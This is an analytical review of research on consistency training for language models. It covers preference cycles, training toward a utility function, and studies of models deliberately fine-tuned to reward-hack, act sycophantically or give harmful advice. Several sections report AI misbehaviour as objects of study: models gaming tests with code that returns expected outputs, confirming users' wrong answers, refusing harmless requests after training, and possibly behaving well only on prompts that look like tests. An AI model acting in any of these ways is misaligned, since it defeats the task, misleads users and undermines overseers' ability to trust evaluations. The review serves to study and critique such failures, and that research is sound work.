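If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, they sum to 2.7, which is 0.7 above the limit. With s for the sum, a penalty could be

L = max(0, s − 2)² + max(0, 1 − s)²

The penalty is 0.49 in the example. Its derivative with respect to each probability is 1.4, so if training could change the probabilities directly, a gradient step of size 0.1 would lower each one from 0.9 to 0.76 and their sum to 2.28. Further steps would bring all three toward two thirds. Like the loss on a pair of wordings, this penalty needs no label for the best option.

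A chooser with these probabilities could also accept bets that guarantee a loss of at least the excess, 0.7. Suppose that for each of the three statements there is a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true of a ranking drawn later. Someone who treats 0.9 as the fair price of each ticket would pay $2.70 for all three. At most two of the statements can be true of any ranking, so the tickets pay out at most $2 and the buyer loses at least 70 cents.

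The penalty allows a model to choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so that its majority choices form a cycle. A model that draws equally often from the three rankings in the voting example chooses this way, so the noisy rankings that the limits assume can produce such a cycle.

A stricter rule, strong stochastic transitivity, excludes this case. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, A should beat C at least two thirds of the time, but it does so only one third of the time.

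### Cycles within a single wording

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models against the stricter rule. A single ranking with noise always satisfies this rule if each option has a fixed score and the noise added to each score is independent and of the same kind. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, under four versions of the instructions and in both orders.

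In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice rates fell short of the rule, averaged over all sets of three items, and subtracted the shortfall in data simulated from one noisy ranking. To check whether mixing prompts had caused the cycles, they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of instructions and order. The models' shortfall still exceeded the simulated one in every combination, for all 27 pairings of model and task that they list. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

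This is direct evidence that intransitivity and dependence on wording are separate problems. The intransitivity appears even when the wording is fixed, so training could make the answers agree across all eight combinations without removing the intransitivity.

The evidence on item labels is weaker. Chawla and colleagues showed the models each item under a random letter, and they count this as a control for label bias. But their published algorithm draws the two letters once for each pair of items and keeps them for every version of the instructions and both orders. If a model favours some letters, an item that gets one has an advantage in all eight combinations. Because the advantage changes from pair to pair, this bias alone could produce cycles. They suggest repeating the test with fixed letters but don't report doing so.

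The simulated comparison is also approximate, because it uses each item's average win rate in place of its hidden score. This works well only when the scores are fairly close together, so the paper's claim that no single noisy ranking could explain the choices is somewhat stronger than the test supports.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model mixes several rankings, each coherent on its own, as in the voting paradox. They fitted a statistical model with up to five weighted rankings. On the city task, the main ranking for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st of 50 cities, while two others with a combined weight of 41% put it third. On pairs of items left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

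A mixture of rankings doesn't account for all the intransitivity, though. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fit gave a single ranking, even though the excess was nearly 8 points, among the largest in the study. The fit also gave a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, where the excess was about 3 points.

If the mixture explanation is right, the cycle penalty above would be zero for these models however often their majority choices cycled, because any mixture of rankings keeps the sum around a cycle between 1 and 2. Removing those cycles would require choosing one ranking and getting the model to use it.

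### Steady rankings that depend on presentation

The opposite combination also occurs. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Three of the tests are relevant here:

- For transitivity, the models compared three portfolios in pairs. When the first two choices formed a chain (A over B, B over C), the test checked whether the third agreed with it. A model that chose at random would pass half the time.
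- For label invariance, which the paper calls reflexivity, both options were the same portfolio. The score is 1 if the model gives the two letters equal probability and 0 if it always picks the same letter.
- For independence of irrelevant alternatives, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. The score is 1 if the odds between the original two stay the same. If the odds triple, it is 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.

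| Model | Transitivity | Same portfolio under two letters | Worse third option added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score of the 12 models, although the paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models preferred it. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models respect the economic content of a choice but not its irrelevant features.

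The failures on the second test are less serious than they look, because always picking the first of two identical portfolios does no harm. The third test is more worrying. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that adding a useless option to the list changes the odds by a factor of about 15. This usually alters how strongly a model prefers one portfolio, and it changes the choice only when the model rates the two nearly equally.

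Adding a third option changes the set of options, so it isn't a rewording. Choosing consistently when an option is added is another form of coherence that training on pairs of wordings leaves out, because the two-option and three-option prompts fall in different groups.

The high transitivity scores are also limited evidence of coherence. Buchanan and Foster averaged each comparison over both orders of the options, which removed any cycles caused by position. Each portfolio has only two numbers, so a simple rule for trading return against risk gives a ranking. Their test also counts only cycles in the majority choices, while Chawla and colleagues also counted cases where a preference kept its direction but was too weak, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second on the same data.

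### Training toward one utility function

A utility function gives each option a single score, and choosing the higher score can never produce a cycle. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward the function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and β sets how heavily risk counts against it. They used two targets, β = 0.0001, which nearly ignores risk, and β = 0.0045. Three portfolios show the difference:

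| Portfolio | Return | Standard deviation | Score, β = 0.0001 | Score, β = 0.0045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 6 | 10 | 5.99 | 5.39 |
| Medium risk | 10 | 20 | 9.95 | 7.75 |
| High risk | 14 | 40 | 13.82 | 5.92 |

The first target favours the high-risk portfolio and the second favours the medium one. For each question, the target is the difference between the two scores times a constant, β, and the loss is the squared difference between that target and the model's log odds for the two letters. The targets are consistent with each other because they all come from one set of scores. With β = 0.0045, they favour medium over high by 1.83 and high over low by 0.53, so they must favour medium over low by 2.36. A model that matched every target exactly would have no cycles in its preferences.

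After training, Buchanan and Foster estimated β from the model's choices on questions it had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 for the first target and 0.00456 for the second, which are off by 13% and 1.3%. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets, so the differences are small but statistically significant. The new questions had the same form as the training questions with different numbers, so the result doesn't show that the risk attitude carries over to other kinds of decision or to longer reasoning.

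The experiment also gives some evidence on whether enforcing one kind of consistency improves another. An earlier version of the training used only the utility targets. The full version added penalties for changing the odds when the options swap places or a worse third option appears, and for favouring one letter when both portfolios are the same.

| Test, after training | β = 0.0045, targets only | β = 0.0045, full version | β = 0.0001, targets only | β = 0.0001, full version |
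| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same portfolio under two letters | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| Worse third option added | 0.587 | 0.800 | 0.355 | 0.948 |
| Transitivity | 0.999 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With β = 0.0045, the added penalties made the model less sensitive to a useless third option, but transitivity fell, with five of 120 sets of three portfolios forming cycles. The two transitivity scores may come from different test sets, since the earlier score is 0.9994 and a single cycle among 120 sets would give 0.992. With β = 0.0001, the added penalties came with much larger gains and no cycles, but that run also had more training data, more passes over it and a different scale for the targets.

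The full version even includes a penalty on cycles. Let g_AB be the model's log odds of choosing A over B. The penalty grows with the size of g_AB + g_BC − g_AC, and increases further when a choice goes against the target ranking or agrees with it too weakly. The penalty may never have taken effect, because the paper's list of training data includes no sets of three portfolios for it to act on, so the fall in transitivity is not evidence that such a penalty fails.

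This penalty is much stricter than the limit on the sum around a cycle. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.9 each has no cycle, and its sum of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 is within the limit. But the odds of choosing A over B and B over C are each 9 to 1, and under the penalty they should multiply to 81 to 1 for A over C, so the penalty pushes the probability of choosing A over C from 0.9 toward 0.988.

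### The general case for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency in general. They treat methods such as BCT and RMCT as special cases of this approach. Their argument has four main steps.

They start from the premise that ordinary training scores each response separately, so it misses failures that appear only when responses to related prompts are compared. This is hard to dispute, and the cycle in the town's choices is another example, since each choice looks reasonable alone.

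Pres and colleagues accept that scoring responses separately could still produce consistency, given a suitable model and enough data, but they argue that easily available data is running out while the failures persist. Buchanan and Foster's first version of the training is a partial counterexample. It scored every question separately, using targets from one utility function, and the trained model had almost no cycles in its preferences. But the untrained model already scored 0.994 on transitivity, so there was little to fix. Scoring responses together has a clearer advantage when the developer has no utility function to supply.

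They then claim that it is easier to specify how answers should relate than to specify the answers, and that language models can judge whether a relation holds. But their own example specifies the relation incorrectly. For factual questions, they propose that when two statements contradict each other, the model's true-or-false verdicts on them should also contradict. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" contradict each other, but both are false, so the rule as written penalizes a model for correctly calling both false. The rule should forbid only calling both statements true.

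Finally, they propose a consistency function φ that scores a whole group of prompts and answers. It is 0 if the answers satisfy the required relation and −1 otherwise. Training raises the average of φ together with an ordinary objective, included to prevent trivial solutions.

Because φ can take any number of prompts, it can formally cover choices across different sets of options. The group would be the three comparisons among the clinic, school and bridge, and φ would be −1 whenever the three sampled answers form a cycle. Pres and colleagues don't work through such a case. Their examples include sycophancy, factual consistency and whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but not preference cycles. If the model answers the three prompts independently, φ works out as follows:

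| Probability of each choice around the cycle | Sum | Excess over the limit of 2 | Average φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | −0.73 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always follows one ranking | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the penalty on the sum, φ also penalizes a model that is merely undecided, because three choices made by coin flip form a cycle a quarter of the time. φ is zero only when the model's answers never form a cycle, as when the model always follows one ranking. Any ranking works, including alphabetical order. Pres and colleagues rely on the ordinary objective to exclude such solutions, but that objective doesn't constrain choices that have no correct answer.

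Pres and colleagues also discuss a risk that grows as the constraints become broader. A model strongly pressured to be consistent across many situations might do best by forming a stable picture of itself, including what it tends to do and how people treat it. That picture could help a model with bad aims recognize when someone is testing it. They don't consider this risk decisive, because they expect models that can reliably describe their own behaviour to be easier to oversee.

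They hope that training on some consistency relations will teach models to respect others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones. The paper reports no experiment on this. BCT made models less swayed by a user's guess, but that gain did not carry over even to paraphrased questions, which is a smaller step than going from consistency across wordings to avoiding preference cycles.

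## When consistency preserves a bad answer or removes a relevant difference

Consistency training teaches a model to copy its behavior on a reference prompt, so it can spread bad behavior to other prompts. It can also do harm when the reference answer is good, if the paired prompts differ in a way that should change the answer.

### Seven methods on models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to models that already misbehave. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and fine-tuned copies of them to have one of four faults:

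- Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many topics that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers, in this case subtly risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works only in the training data. Here the models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".
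- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The fine-tuning data contained only users who were right, so the models learned to confirm without checking.

With five fine-tuning runs for each fault on each of the five smaller models, and one run for each fault on the two largest, they had 108 faulty models. They then applied BCT, ACT and five methods in which the model writes its own training answers:

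- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an answer in three formats and keeps the plain one only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
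- Self-rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains it on the answer with the score attached.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the fault became less common. Each figure for a single method is based on 20 to 27 runs.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-confidence | 41 | 50 | 33 | 15 |
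| Diverse decoding | 74 | 43 | 64 | 42 |
| Multi-view | 41 | 76 | 37 | 22 |
| Self-refinement | 74 | 78 | 52 | 22 |
| Self-rewarding | 37 | 70 | 63 | 26 |
| ACT | 100 | 95 | 30 | 10 |
| BCT | 95 | 95 | 70 | 35 |
| All runs | 63 | 72 | 50 | 25 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell in most runs, though three of the methods reduced reward hacking in less than half of their runs. Spurious correlations rose about as often as they fell. Sycophancy fell in only a quarter of runs, and no method reduced it in more than 42% of its runs.

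Africa and Mani describe the remaining sycophancy runs as increases, but they counted only the runs in which sycophancy fell, so the remaining runs include those with no change. Some models probably had little room to get worse, since the models already confirmed 77.6% of wrong answers on average. Diverse decoding lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points on average, while the other four methods that use the model's own answers raised it by 4 to 8 points.

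The reported odds of the overall sycophancy result arising by chance are about 1 in 10¹¹. That figure is too small because the calculation treats the 174 runs as independent, although they came from at most 27 starting models, each of which went through several methods. The direction of the result is still fairly secure.

Self-training did not always push a model toward what it already did most of the time. Before self-training, the reward-hacking models hacked rewards 76.1% of the time, nearly as often as the sycophantic models were sycophantic, yet reward hacking usually fell.

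### When choosing the top-scoring answer makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani derive a condition under which selecting among candidate answers makes a fault more common. The model writes k answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one for training. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is bad. If η never falls as s rises, the kept answer is at least as likely to be bad as a randomly chosen one, and that probability never falls as k grows. If η never rises with s, the kept answer is no more likely to be bad than a randomly chosen one. Both results follow because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score.

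Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low. In one case, 70% of high-scoring answers and 30% of low-scoring answers are bad. In the other, the percentages are swapped.

| Candidates | Chance that the kept answer scores high | Bad answers kept, if high scores are worse | Bad answers kept, if high scores are better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 65% | 35% |
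| 16 | nearly 100% | 70% | 30% |

If high-scoring and low-scoring answers are bad equally often, selecting by score doesn't change how often the chosen answers are bad. This condition describes the answers chosen for training, and a model trained on them could still behave differently. It also applies only to methods that select by score, which in the main experiment are self-confidence and, more loosely, diverse decoding.

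In most of the measurements, η was nearly flat. For diverse decoding on a 70-billion-parameter model that reward-hacked, the share of bad answers ranged from 47% to 56% across ten score bands. With curves that flat, selection could shift the rate by only a few points. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 28 points on the smaller models, so something other than selection must explain most of the change.

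Africa and Mani then varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B. With one candidate, reward hacking fell by 15% to 22% across the three methods they tried, even though there was nothing to select. This was the largest or nearly the largest reduction for each method.

These percentages appear to be relative changes in a small count, because the starting rate of 22.78% is 41 answers out of 180 and almost every reported change is a multiple of 1/41. If so, the 22% reduction is nine fewer bad answers, and many of the differences between settings are only two or three answers. The starting rate is also far below the 76% that Africa and Mani report elsewhere for the same model and fault.

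A control called greedy self-training gives better evidence. The model writes one answer per prompt, taking the most probable token at each step, and the developer fine-tunes it on those answers without scoring or selecting them. This lowered reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so much of the benefit seems to come from fine-tuning a model on its own output. Sycophancy also fell, by 0.7 points on average, and Africa and Mani infer that scoring and refining make it rise elsewhere.

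That inference is less certain. The difference from the control was statistically significant only for multi-view consistency. By the measure in the first table, the control reduced sycophancy in 30% of runs, no better than BCT.

Africa and Mani prefer to explain most of the effects by a shift in the training distribution, where the answers used for training differ as a group from those the model would normally give. They define the size of the shift as the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. But when there is only one candidate, the training answers are samples from the model itself, drawn with slightly less randomness than usual. The shift should then be small, yet the measured effect was as large as with selection. They regard the full causal account as an open question.

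They also suggest why the faults respond differently. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacks vary a great deal, so pressure toward consistency might reinforce sycophancy and disrupt reward hacking. To support this, they compared the training answers of an 8-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model and found about ten times as much divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This shows how much two models differ, but it would be more relevant to know how much one model's behaviour varies when its prompt is reworded.

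The results also depend on the model. On the two 70-billion-weight models, reward hacking did not fall in any of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. This is only weak evidence that the direction of the effect can change with model size, because there was one starting model per fault and model type. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and barely changed on the version that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

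### Why BCT and ACT raised sycophancy here

Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues used BCT to make models less sycophantic, but in this experiment average sycophancy rose. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, and the average starting rate among the faulty models.

| Fault | Starting rate | Change after ACT | Change after BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
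| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs under ACT, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Under BCT it fell in 7 of 20, which is compatible with no consistent effect.

Three parts of the set-up differ from the study by Chua and colleagues:

| | Chua and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
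| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, which picked the cued wrong option 35.5% of the time | Models fine-tuned to confirm users' answers, which confirmed 77.6% of wrong ones |
| Reference | The model's saved answer from before training | The model's current next-token probabilities on the clean prompt |
| Pairs | One multiple-choice question, with and without a remark favouring a random option | A request to calculate, and a user's wrong calculation followed by "Is this right?" |

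Africa and Mani point to a difference in the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models that usually behaved well on clean prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that their answers to clean prompts often contained the fault, and BCT and ACT copied it.

This explanation doesn't fit the example pair they print. Its clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without proposing an answer, so the model's reply can't be agreement with a user. If the model correctly answers 7 and then learns to give the same reply to a user who claims the answer is 14, it has learned to correct the user. The explanation would work if some clean prompts contained a user's correct answer, as the data that made these models sycophantic did. The reference would then confirm that answer, and copying it would teach the model to confirm users' answers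 more often.

The target is also less stable than in the original method. Africa and Mani describe BCT in their main text as copying a saved answer, but in their appendix the model being trained supplies a new target at each step, so if the model gets worse on clean prompts, the target gets worse too.

Damage to the models may explain more than any of this. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained by the other five methods scored about 52%. On GPQA, the BCT models averaged 1.5%, far below guessing, so they had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. A model in that state can't exploit a test or give coherent harmful advice, which may account for some of the large reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. The sycophancy judge had only two verdicts, "agreed" and "corrected", so it may have counted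 muddled replies as agreement because they corrected nothing.

The accuracy figures are uncertain. One table gives an average of 37% across all runs of the other five methods, which is impossible if each method averaged 52%. The tables also don't include scores for the faulty models before consistency training, so the first round of fine-tuning may have caused some of the accuracy loss.

Behaviour also changed outside the four faults. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale where 1 is worst, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. This is a loss of safety, as the main text correctly states, although one appendix passage describes it as a gain.

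Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and to test the release model for faults again afterwards. They don't know how well faults created by fine-tuning represent those that arise naturally. Their result is compatible with BCT's success on ordinary models, where the clean answer is usually better.

### What a speaker's choice of wording tells the listener

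A good reference answer doesn't help if the developer has paired two prompts that deserve different answers. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that this is often true of gain and loss wordings. Two wordings are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information-equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Many logically equivalent pairs are not information-equivalent.

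Speakers have reasons for their wording. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup, and participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for the half-empty one. Both phrases describe the same amount of water, but "half-empty" more strongly suggests that the cup was full before.

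The wording of a medical choice can also carry relevant information. Suppose a surgeon quotes an operation's survival rate 80% of the time when its results are better than those of the alternatives and 40% of the time when they are worse, and otherwise quotes the death rate. For a patient who knows this and starts out thinking both cases equally likely, hearing the survival rate raises the chance that the operation is the better option to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. Hearing the death rate lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. It is reasonable for the patient to lean toward the operation after hearing the survival rate and away from it after hearing the death rate, even though both describe the same risk.

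Defenders of invariance reply that an inference from the wording is sound only if the speaker knows something that the listener doesn't. In the outbreak problem, the text gives every outcome and probability, and no informed speaker is recommending anything. These defenders also argue that a patient who learns that the hospital prints one of the two wordings at random should ignore the wording.

Another objection is that the fall from 72% to 22% in the outbreak survey seems like a large effect for a hint about what the experimenter thinks. But the two programmes save the same number of people on average, so someone with no strong preference might let a faint hint decide. The survey data don't show how many students reasoned this way and how many simply reacted to the word "die".

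Speakers can also choose their words to manipulate. A salesman who knows that customers take gain wording as a sign of approval will use it for every product, and customers then learn nothing about the product from the wording. A model that follows such hints gives whoever writes the prompt some control over its choices.

A developer usually writes a script that produces both wordings of every training question. The wording in that data carries no information about the right answer, so the model does best by ignoring it. This is appropriate when users copy a question from a standard form, but it may be wrong when a patient repeats a surgeon's words, because the surgeon's choice of words may carry information.

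Even when the choice should stay the same, the rest of the reply may need to differ. Someone who asks about a 10% risk of death may be frightened and want that risk explained. BCT would train the model to give the reply it wrote for the survival wording, including its tone and emphasis. RMCT could match only how often the model recommends the operation and let the explanation differ.

### A user's opinion can be evidence

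A user's stated guess is a clearer case, because users often know things. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each, and the user says the answer is B. If such users' mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, how far the model should move depends on how often those users are right.

| How often the user is right | Probability of A | Probability of B | Best answer |
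| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, the same as guessing | 50% | 30% | A |
| 60% | 24% | 66% | B |
| Never | 71% | 0% | A |

For the 60% case, the model multiplies each of its probabilities by the chance that the user would say B if that option were correct. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B and 0.5 × 0.133 ≈ 0.067 for A. The products for all four options sum to about 0.273, and dividing each product by this sum gives the percentages.

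BCT trains the model toward the answer it gave before it saw the user's suggestion, whether or not that suggestion is evidence about the correct answer. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so ignoring it was correct. Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues used suggestions that were always wrong. None of these training sets represents users who know more than the model.

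Most of the tests can't detect when a model ignores correct suggestions, because they only count how often it adopts wrong ones. A model that ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include a known proportion of correct suggestions and score the model on whether it reaches the right answer.

Some statements by a user are part of the question rather than evidence about the answer. In the clean version of one pair that Africa and Mani print, the user asks whether to invest a small emergency fund or leave it in a savings account. In the wrapped version the user adds, "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns." BCT and ACT train the model to respond to both versions as it does to the clean one.

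They chose this sentence because it triggered risky advice in their faulty models. But willingness to take risks is a preference that a financial adviser would normally take into account. A careful adviser might still say to keep an emergency fund in savings, but should explain why in light of what the client said. If a developer trained a model on many pairs like this one, it could learn to disregard people's stated preferences, and doing so would lower the training loss.

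### Over-correction on harmless prompts

Gautam and colleagues measured this kind of over-correction in an experiment on biographical facts, where BCT stopped the model from taking on harmless identities as well as harmful ones. That is useful when the facts covertly describe a dictator, but it would get in the way of a teacher who supplies facts about Marie Curie and wants the model to speak as her.

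The quality of the answers also changed. A judge model rated, from 0 to 100, how well the answers fitted human values when the prompt included 32 facts about a person.

| Training | Took on harmful identities | Score, harmful people | Took on harmless identities | Score, harmless people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
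| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

MLPCT lowered the score for harmless people from 90 to 60, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer engage constructively with biographical context. Oddly, though, all 20 harmless people scored exactly 60 and all 24 harmful people scored exactly 100. If the model had simply stopped using the facts, its answers and scores should have been similar for both groups. The uniform 60 might come from a stock reply or a scoring error, so the loss of engagement is plausible but not well established.

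Refusing harmless requests is the better-documented problem. Irpan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about a quarter of harmless requests after BCT. Han and colleagues report that BCT and OPCT protected gpt-oss-20b about equally well against an adaptive attacker, but that BCT made the model refuse many more harmless requests and become much less useful.

The training data make this outcome likely. Both groups' pairs contained only harmful requests, so a model can lower its loss either by judging whether the request is harmful or by refusing anything that looks like role-play. Adding harmless requests in the same kind of wrapper, with the model's own helpful replies as targets, would raise the loss for such blanket refusals.

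OPCT can over-correct too, even when its reference prompt warns against refusing. To teach models to mention safety facts, Han and colleagues instructed the frozen copy to answer helpfully, include the safety information and not refuse. Two of the three models handled harmless questions at least as well after training as before. Llama 3.1 8B became too cautious, which they attribute to refusals about a few of the safety facts rather than a general collapse.

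One of their success examples shows the same tendency. A user asks for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The model trained with BCT-style fine-tuning gives a recipe and doesn't mention the choking hazard. The OPCT model, a version of Qwen3-4B, explains the hazard but declines to recommend such a recipe. A recipe with the tomatoes cut up would be more helpful.

### Consistency only where it looks like training

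Imran and colleagues raise a different worry, that a model might learn to recognise prompts that test for consistency, behave consistently on those, and keep its old behaviour everywhere else. They compare this to evaluation gaming, where a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test.

One argument is that a model has a fault because some part of training pushes it toward that fault, as when people reward replies that agree with them. Consistency training adds an opposing push without removing the original one. If both are strong, the model can satisfy both by being consistent on prompts that resemble the consistency data and agreeing with the user on the rest. The developer would then see good results on every consistency test while the fault remained in ordinary use.

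Imran and colleagues therefore advise against making consistency training standard for released models until someone has studied this failure. They suggest keeping a consistency-trained copy of the main model as a diagnostic tool. If the two behave very differently on a safety test, the main model may be responding to signs that it is being tested. But consistency training can change other behaviour as well, so a false alarm is hard to rule out.

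None of the studies described here reports a model that recognised consistency training and behaved consistently only during it, and none included an experiment designed to find one. The nearest evidence is of simpler failures, such as the models that resisted biographical facts placed before a question but not after it. Those models may just not have learned to handle the new position, which would not require recognising a test.

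Suppose training cuts the effect of a cue from 35 points to 5 on test-like prompts, but only to 30 on natural ones. The model may be recognizing tests, or the training may have generalized poorly. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment could keep the question and the cue fixed and change only the signs of a test, such as the multiple-choice format or an artificial-sounding instruction. If adding those signs to a natural prompt reduced the effect to 5 points and removing them restored it to 30, recognition would be the more likely explanation. A model's written reasoning could provide further evidence if it mentions being tested, but BCT tends to suppress mentions of a cue, so it might also suppress mentions of a test.
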